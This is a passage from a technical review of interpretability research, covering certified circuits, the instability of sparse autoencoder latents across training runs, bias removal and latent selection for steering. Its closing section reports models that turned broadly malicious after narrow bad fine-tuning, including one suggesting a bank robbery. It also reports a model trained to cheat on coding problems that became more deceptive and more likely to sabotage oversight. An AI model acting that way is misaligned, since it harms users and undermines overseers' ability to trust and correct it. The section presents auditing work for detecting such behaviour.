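The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so r = 1. A stricter threshold would not raise r to 2, because only 36% of the subsamples omit both photographs when two are changed. Certifying more changes requires deleting more examples. The largest radius in the experiments, 59, requires deleting nearly 99% of them each time, which works only with a large set of examples.

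Anani and colleagues claim with 99.9% confidence that the circuit stays unchanged after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions, but the formula seems to support a weaker guarantee. For example, an algorithm might always include a certain neuron unless one odd photograph is present. Without that photograph, the neuron gets 100% of the votes. If the photograph is swapped into the dataset and appears in 40% of the subsamples, the neuron's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so a new run of the method would leave the neuron out.

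The certificate also does not establish that a stable component belongs to the concept. If every crocodile photograph shows water, a neuron for water will be selected every time. The certificate does not cover small changes to an image's pixels either, which Hadad and colleagues' proofs address. In practice, however, the abstentions seem to remove some accidental features. In the circuit for digital watches, the retained neurons responded to dials and watch faces, while many in the abstaining group responded to hands and wrists.

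The certified circuits are also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. On the later-year task, the shares were 1% and 4%. These figures are for the circuit size at which each method was most accurate, and for the language tasks Anani and colleagues also report results for the best deletion rate and threshold on each task. Choosing settings by their results favours the certified circuits somewhat, because the baseline has fewer settings to choose from.

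The accuracy figures for images should be read with more caution, because each circuit is scored only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits in the vision model ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94% and the full model 7%. The circuits may beat the full model only because they lack the neurons that make other answers more likely.

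## The case that there is no single set of features to find

Knockoffs, e-values and certified circuits all take the list of candidate units as given. If a researcher keeps the false discovery rate at 5% over the latents of one SAE, that guarantee doesn't extend to the latents of a second SAE trained on the same activations. Some researchers think this dependence on the dictionary is a deeper problem than any error rate, because if many different dictionaries explain a model's activations equally well, even a better selection method is still selecting from arbitrary units.

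Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Someone who knows only that a + b = 10 can't work out a, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. Sceptics claim that the features of a neural network may be unidentifiable in the same way.

### Latents that split and combine as the dictionary grows

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made up of units that can't be broken down into smaller ones. They compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

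A larger dictionary is known to cause feature splitting. In earlier work, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The number of base64 latents a researcher can select therefore depends on the dictionary size chosen for the SAE.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. To find them, Leask and colleagues insert a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE represents the same thing twice. There are too many combinations to test, so for GPT-2 they use a shortcut and count a latent as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

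Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel in this sense compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and on text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

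Latents also combine, so the larger dictionary isn't simply a more detailed version of the smaller one. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single "blue square" latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, nine combined latents give a lower loss than six separate ones, although they carry no extra information. A researcher who looks for "blue" among the nine will find three latents, each of which also requires a particular shape.

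Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. For example, the parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Many of the meta-SAE's entries had close counterparts in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

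However, the meta-SAE's parts account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The meta-SAE also shows only that a direction is close to a sum of others. It doesn't test whether the model processes Einstein as one thing or several, which is a causal question. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

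### Several explanations of one small network

Circuits have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list and test every candidate explanation. One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly.

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or the place. For example, one of several algorithms for XOR is "a or b, but not both", which needs OR and AND as intermediate values. Another is "a without b, or b without a", which needs two other intermediate values. Both give the right output in all four rows of the truth table, so a researcher has to look inside the network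 to tell which one it uses.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate value. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm gets a score of 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each scored 1 at several different places in it. When they searched for circuits first, they found many that compute XOR without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute.

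This shows that an explanation can pass these tests perfectly without being the only one that does. It is harder to judge how far the result applies to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so even testing all of them rules out few explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which would eliminate more explanations, but it also has many more places to look for them, and nobody can list all the candidates. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several could each be good enough to predict or control a model.

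### One plane and two sets of directions

Two SAEs can have no latents in common and still capture the same concept. Suppose a concept such as hue fills a plane in activation space, with the colours arranged around a circle. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One training run learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

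The first SAE reconstructs an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees with one latent at strength 1. The second uses its latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1. Their sideways parts cancel, and their forward parts add up to cos 60° + cos 60° = 1. For an activation at 60 degrees, the second SAE uses one latent and the first uses two. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, both dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly and have the same average penalty, so no amount of data will favour either one.

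Each direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so comparing single latents would show no matches between the two runs, even though both sets of directions span the same plane.

If the second run's three directions were turned by a random angle, the distance to the nearest neighbour would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 60 degrees, the worst case. The cut-off, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to about 45.6 degrees, so the latents would pass it 76% of the time. Partial overlap between runs is therefore expected if some concepts fill planes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that concepts with several dimensions allow several valid sets of latents, so runs should be expected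 to differ.

### Retraining with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAEs differ between training runs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Two SAEs can store the same latents in different positions, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

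Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Adding seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many seeds were added.

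Some latents found in only one run were meaningful. One of them fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would fire, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and an unrelated meaning. A researcher with only the second SAE could not have selected it. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

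The overlap shrank as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each token. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

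With only a few runs, it is hard to tell a latent that usually recurs from one that was lucky. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They take one SAE as the anchor and look for each of its latents in the other N = 95. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i in the anchor, and dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in run k, the estimated probability that latent i reappears is

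p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a close match in 76 of the 95 runs gets 0.8. This is similar to stability selection, but with random seeds in place of random halves of the data.

The average was about 0.75, which is also the average share of latents that two runs have in common. This is much higher than the 42% on Pythia, but the comparison isn't exact. The GPT-2 dictionaries are half the size and come from a different part of a different model, and their latents only need matching decoder directions to count as shared. The matches are not due to chance, since a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the nearest of 16,384 others.

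Most latents were near one end of the scale. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average firing rate per token | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that mention "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that mention "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
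| Effective rank, as a share of 768 dimensions | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

Unstable latents tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. GPT-5 could use written explanations of the latents to tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy.

Unstable latents also matter less to the model's output on average. The researchers removed a random set of stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. So discarding unstable latents loses little on ordinary text. But a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand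 can't contribute much to such an average, even if the model depends on it when it fires.

More training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with an L1 penalty did better, with only 0.3% of latents unstable and 81% stable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. The stable majority collapsed when the researchers used a GPT-2 with random weights, so it isn't just a product of SAE training.

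### The region that unstable latents share

When a latent does not reappear, either the new dictionary lacks its direction or the new SAE covers the same region with other directions, as in the plane example. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They first measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions fills, with little weight given to dimensions the set hardly uses. The effective rank was about 450 to 500 for the unstable latents and 615 to 620 for the stable ones.

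They then took the r main directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the variance among another run's unstable latents these directions captured. The directions captured nearly as much as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run also worked about equally well on another run.

However, the shared region covers 480 of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture 62.5% of the squared length of a typical direction, so a large overlap would mean little by itself. The more telling result is that one run's main directions fit another run almost as well as its own. The unstable set is about a fifth the size of the stable one, which could explain part of the difference in rank, because smaller sets of directions tend to fill a space less evenly.

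To check whether a shared region could produce unstable latents, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the twenty reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane they shared.

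This experiment also weakens the sceptics' inference. The artificial data had a single correct list of 100 features, yet the runs still disagreed about twenty of them. Disagreement between seeds therefore shows that SAE training can't identify the units, but the model could still have a definite set. A sceptic can reply that a true set doesn't help anyone select features if no method can recover it, and that nobody has a list of correct features for a real language model. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only to have found a mechanism that produces some unstable latents.

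### Training for agreement

A researcher can build a dictionary from the latents that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built the same way from the latents least likely to reappear was much worse. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Some of the chosen latents also drifted towards less stable directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

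Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that a single SAE can be consistent with the right design and training. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, because otherwise each new SAE has to be labelled from scratch and nobody can replicate a circuit built from its latents. Their score is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching π:

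PW-MCC = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

where d and d′ are the directions in two dictionaries of n latents each. TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached about 0.80.

A score of 0.80 conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because it is an average cosine and they are shares of latents above a cut-off. If three quarters of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35, the average is 0.80, but a quarter of the latents have no close counterpart. Taking the absolute value of the cosine can also hide a disagreement. In the plane example, the directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees are the opposites of those at 240, 0 and 120, so the two dictionaries get a perfect score of 1. Yet the latent at 180 degrees is inactive on the activations where its partner at 0 degrees is strongest.

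Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from dictionary learning. The theorem assumes that each activation uses at most k latents, that the SAE reconstructs it exactly, and that no two different combinations of at most k latents give the same activation. With sufficiently varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards all three conditions.

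In a test with 16 known features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs with an L1 penalty. The researchers gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct k, but nobody knows either value for a language model.

The theorem doesn't cover the plane example because it allows negative strengths. An activation at 0 degrees equals the first latent at strength 1, but it also equals the latents at 120 and 240 degrees at strength −1 each, so two combinations of at most two latents give the same activation. The proof also uses k·C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, this number has 363 digits, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for a real SAE. The formula is far from a minimum, though, since the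 16-feature test succeeded with about a twentieth of the examples the formula gives for that test.

Researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 training in the settings they chose, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The 96-SAE study's results for GPT-2 match those of Paulo and Belrose, who suggested that different numbers of dead latents could explain part of the conflict, since consistency scores depend on whether dead latents are counted.

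Penalising large weights can also raise agreement. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also reduced about 90% of the latents to zero, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one comparison. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an unpenalised SAE of that size to check.

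They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of samples with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These rates exclude latents for which the automatic labelling gave no valid explanation. With the penalty, 115 of the 300 sampled latents were excluded, and counting all their samples as failures would lower the success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

Aligned training raises agreement without discarding latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that many latents have an encoder vector w almost perpendicular to their decoder direction d, and that these latents tend to be hard to interpret. In the simplest case, one latent has to reconstruct an activation x by itself, so x = (w · x)d. Since x is then a multiple of d, this requires w · d = 1. Brzozowski and Chung impose this condition on every latent by training a free vector a and computing the encoder from it:

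w = a + d(1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²

Taking the dot product with d gives a · d + 1 − a · d = 1 for any a. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents agreed more closely across seeds throughout training when trained this way than ordinary ones did. The method also nearly eliminated dead latents and usually improved reconstruction, so the higher agreement doesn't come from using fewer latents. It has been tested on only two small models so far.

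### Archetypal SAEs and a shared starting point

A dispute over another method shows how easily a measure of agreement can mislead. Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025 and reported that their dictionaries were more stable. Each direction has to be a weighted average of fixed reference points cⱼ, with weights Wᵢⱼ that are non-negative and add up to 1:

dᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ cⱼ

The reference points are usually the centres of k-means clusters of the activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its average.

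Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from the starting point, not from this constraint. Each decoder direction starts at a reference point, and k-means gives the same points in every run. Two runs therefore start with identical decoders, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random directions.

To separate the effect of the k-means starting point from that of the constraint, they gave the same starting point to an ordinary TopK SAE without the constraint. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched directions, so lower means closer agreement. R² measures reconstruction quality, and higher is better.

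| SAE | Images: distance | Images: R² | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed more closely between runs than archetypal SAEs did, and they reconstructed the activations better. In the reverse test, the researchers gave archetypal SAEs random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction in one archetypal run to the nearest direction in the other had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary SAEs with random starts had reached 0.17.

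Their second objection concerns the cosine itself. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so do the cluster centres, and any two centres will have a high cosine whatever they represent. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation that would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

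The new experiments cover only photographs of rabbits and one layer of one small language model, with no search over settings, and their authors promote a rival method. The experiments also don't settle whether the constraint has other benefits. But the objection about the starting point is sound despite these limits, because anyone can make two runs agree by fixing the seed, and such agreement gives no information about the model. Paulo and Belrose make a related point about a study that matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The study used public SAEs that all started from the same random seed, which may account for some of the matches.

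### Testing a subspace instead of a latent

Unstable dictionaries would matter less if they led to the same conclusions about the model. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim to have found such a case in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to output the solution of a differential equation. They trained three SAEs, each with 512 latents, on a 128-neuron layer in each of 18 networks, which covered six equations. The dictionaries hardly agreed, with matched directions having an average cosine of 0.33 to 0.37 and only 1–2% of latents exceeding 0.7. Random directions in a space of that size would already have a cosine of roughly 0.27 with their nearest neighbours.

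Patil and colleagues nevertheless report that the effects of the latents are stable. When they removed the latent most correlated with a physical quantity, the output changed mostly in a small part of space and time. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within 16.5% of the area on average. When they removed principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, the same share of the change covered 70% of the area.

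The evidence for the claimed stability is weak. The paper compares this localisation across networks trained from different seeds, not across the three SAEs trained on the same network, so it doesn't show that different dictionaries lead to the same result. The text gives a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results table lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. The comparison with control latents is also unclear. The paper defines a negative difference to mean that the chosen latent is more localised than its controls, but the text treats positive differences as successes. Only two of the six equations have a negative average.

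Another response to unstable latents is to select the region they share. In the plane example, the two SAEs give conflicting results if a researcher ablates one latent at a time. For an activation at 0 degrees, removing the active latent in the first SAE leaves nothing of the hue. In the second SAE, removing the latent at 60 degrees leaves the one at 300 degrees at full strength, so the hue shifts by 60 degrees but remains just as strong. To remove the whole plane, the researcher takes perpendicular vectors u₁ and u₂ of length 1 that span it, and replaces the activation h with

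h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂

The result is the same for both SAEs, because they span the same plane. It shows whether the model needs hue at all, but not whether it needs blue in particular. The same formula works for r dimensions with r vectors.

Finding out which latents belong together is difficult. Leask and colleagues grouped latents from two dictionaries if their cosine similarity exceeded a cut-off, then swapped whole groups between the SAEs. On average, this improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. But the same cut-off would leave the six hue latents ungrouped, since the highest cosine similarity between the dictionaries is 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided a cut-off between directions by comparing the spans of many runs, but the region they found in GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions and no single meaning that a person could label.

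Subspaces aren't always unique either. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found several places where the same algorithm passed the interchange test perfectly. A researcher who works with a subspace avoids picking arbitrary directions within it, but may still have to choose between several subspaces that pass the same test.

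## The case for judging features by what they can be used for

Some researchers would judge every selected unit by whether it helps people predict, correct or audit a model better than a simpler tool would. A latent can meet this standard without being the one true unit. For example, if two SAEs divide hue into different latents, someone who only wants a model to stop using colour can remove either set.

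Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should also improve performance on a "real, hard-to-fake" task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the same approach in 2025. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to find out "whether SAEs were a worthwhile technique". The results disappointed both teams, but SAEs have done better on other tasks.

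### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used latents to repair a biased classifier. The classifier reads a short biography, using the activations of Pythia-70M, and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated which of the two the classifier should learn. The repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

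1. Find the circuit of latents behind the classifier's predictions, using gradient-based scores. Here it contained 67 latents.
2. Have a person judge whether each latent is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at the texts on which a latent fired most strongly and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
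3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier further on the original data, with those latents still ablated.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match the gender label about 50% of the time on this balanced set.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
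|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns can also be used to calculate accuracy for different groups. If a is the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b is the accuracy on the other two groups, then profession accuracy is (a + b)/2 and agreement with gender is (a + 1 − b)/2. The original classifier had a = 99% and b = 25%, so it was wrong about most female professors and male nurses. Ablation raised b to 84.5% and lowered a to 92.5%.

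The person's judgement worked as well as gender labels would have. When Marks and colleagues used those labels to choose 55 latents from the circuit, profession accuracy was also 88.5%, and accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the labels gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%. Marks and colleagues gave up on choosing neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable. SHIFT doesn't require the latents to be canonical. Another SAE might divide gender among 30 latents or 90, and SHIFT would still work if a person could recognise them.

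The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. The researchers had created the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the latents. They also did not compare SHIFT with the much simpler method of deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies. Deleting words only works if someone already suspects a gender bias, whereas SHIFT might expose a cue that nobody expected. Testing that advantage would require reviewers who don't know what the bias is.

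### Choosing latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output are different things, so a latent that fires on the word "hair" is often the wrong choice for making a model write about hair. They measured both for latents in Gemma 2.

For each latent, they use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To compute the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

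P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without the amplification. For a token that ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, r/V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

One latent at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no relevant effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, although its input score is 0. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers.

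Arad and colleagues used AxBench, a set of steering tests, to check whether the output score helps. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the final score is their harmonic mean. In Gemma 2 9B, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered latents with the lower SAE scores reported in the AxBench paper, not with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run.

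Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, roughly twice the best filtered result. Even this comparison is biased towards the SAEs, because AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, and a concept whose latent fails the filter drops out of the SAE average but stays in the prompting average. The filter therefore helps a user choose which latents to try, but it doesn't provide a replacement for a latent that fails.

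More recent work screens latents by their output effects at a later stage. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first ranks latents by how much more often they fire on prompts about the task than on neutral ones, and keeps 300. It then steers with each one, adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and discards latents whose total is below 0.01. This cut-off is lenient because a latent can pass by moving half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the concept steer about equally well, which suggests adding latents that a larger dictionary has split from the same concept.

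### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Researchers could choose an SAE by its descriptions alone if easily described latents were also the best for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs of five designs and six sparsity levels, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

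They compare every pair of SAEs and ask whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

τ was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (about 50 active latents per token), where τ was 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active latents per token, τ was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance with only 15 SAEs in the group.

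Since many latents steer poorly whatever their descriptions, the researchers also looked for a way to select the good ones. Their criterion is the change in token confidence. In the version they adopted, p is the probability of the most likely next token, and

ΔC = ln(p before amplifying the latent / p after)

ΔC is −1.39 if amplifying a latent raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if it lowers p from 0.2 to 0.05. The goal is to find latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so a latent can score high without promoting the concept in its description.

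| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper claims that token confidence improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%, but that number is a difference in percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, selecting latents by output score improved on unselected latents by 75%, and selecting them by token confidence improved on unselected latents by 146%, a gap of 71 points. The gaps for the three models average 52.52 points. Dividing the table's scores for token confidence by those for the output score gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

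Even these gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some with only a handful, and kept the one that steered best. All the scores are also low, given that the maximum is 2.

After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 54% of pairs agreed. Noise may explain some of the fall, because an average over a few latents varies more than an average over a hundred. But a more direct test gave a similar result. When the researchers steered only with the most interpretable tenth of latents, the score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen. Someone choosing latents for steering should therefore measure their effects rather than rely on how easy they are to describe.

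### Latents in a model audit

An audit looks for problems in a model that ordinary testing may miss. One is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to earn money by suggesting a bank robbery. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched an SAE for the latents responsible.

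| Stage | Rule | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o | 2.1 million |
| Screen | Largest rise in activation after the bad training, averaged over nine models | 1,000 |
| Steering | Most misalignment when amplified, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent | 10 |

The researchers interpreted the ten latents only after this. The strongest, number 10 in their ranking, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the models given bad training. The rise in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

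They also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona latent was substantially more active, though the models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent can therefore reveal bad training data at shares too low for the test to detect. The researchers see this as a possible early warning, but each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on 5% bad data would later misbehave.

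A model trained to cheat on coding problems provides better evidence that the latent can warn of trouble elsewhere. The researchers had not used this model to select the latent. The model too scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active, and in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues say the study made them more positive about SAEs, which let them progress faster than simpler methods did. But they call the study a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario", because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could recognise it, and they compared models before and after brief training. To imitate an audit without that knowledge, they repeated the screen using only activations on the training data. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100.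 However, the steering stage needs a test for the misbehaviour, and they don't know how it would work without one.

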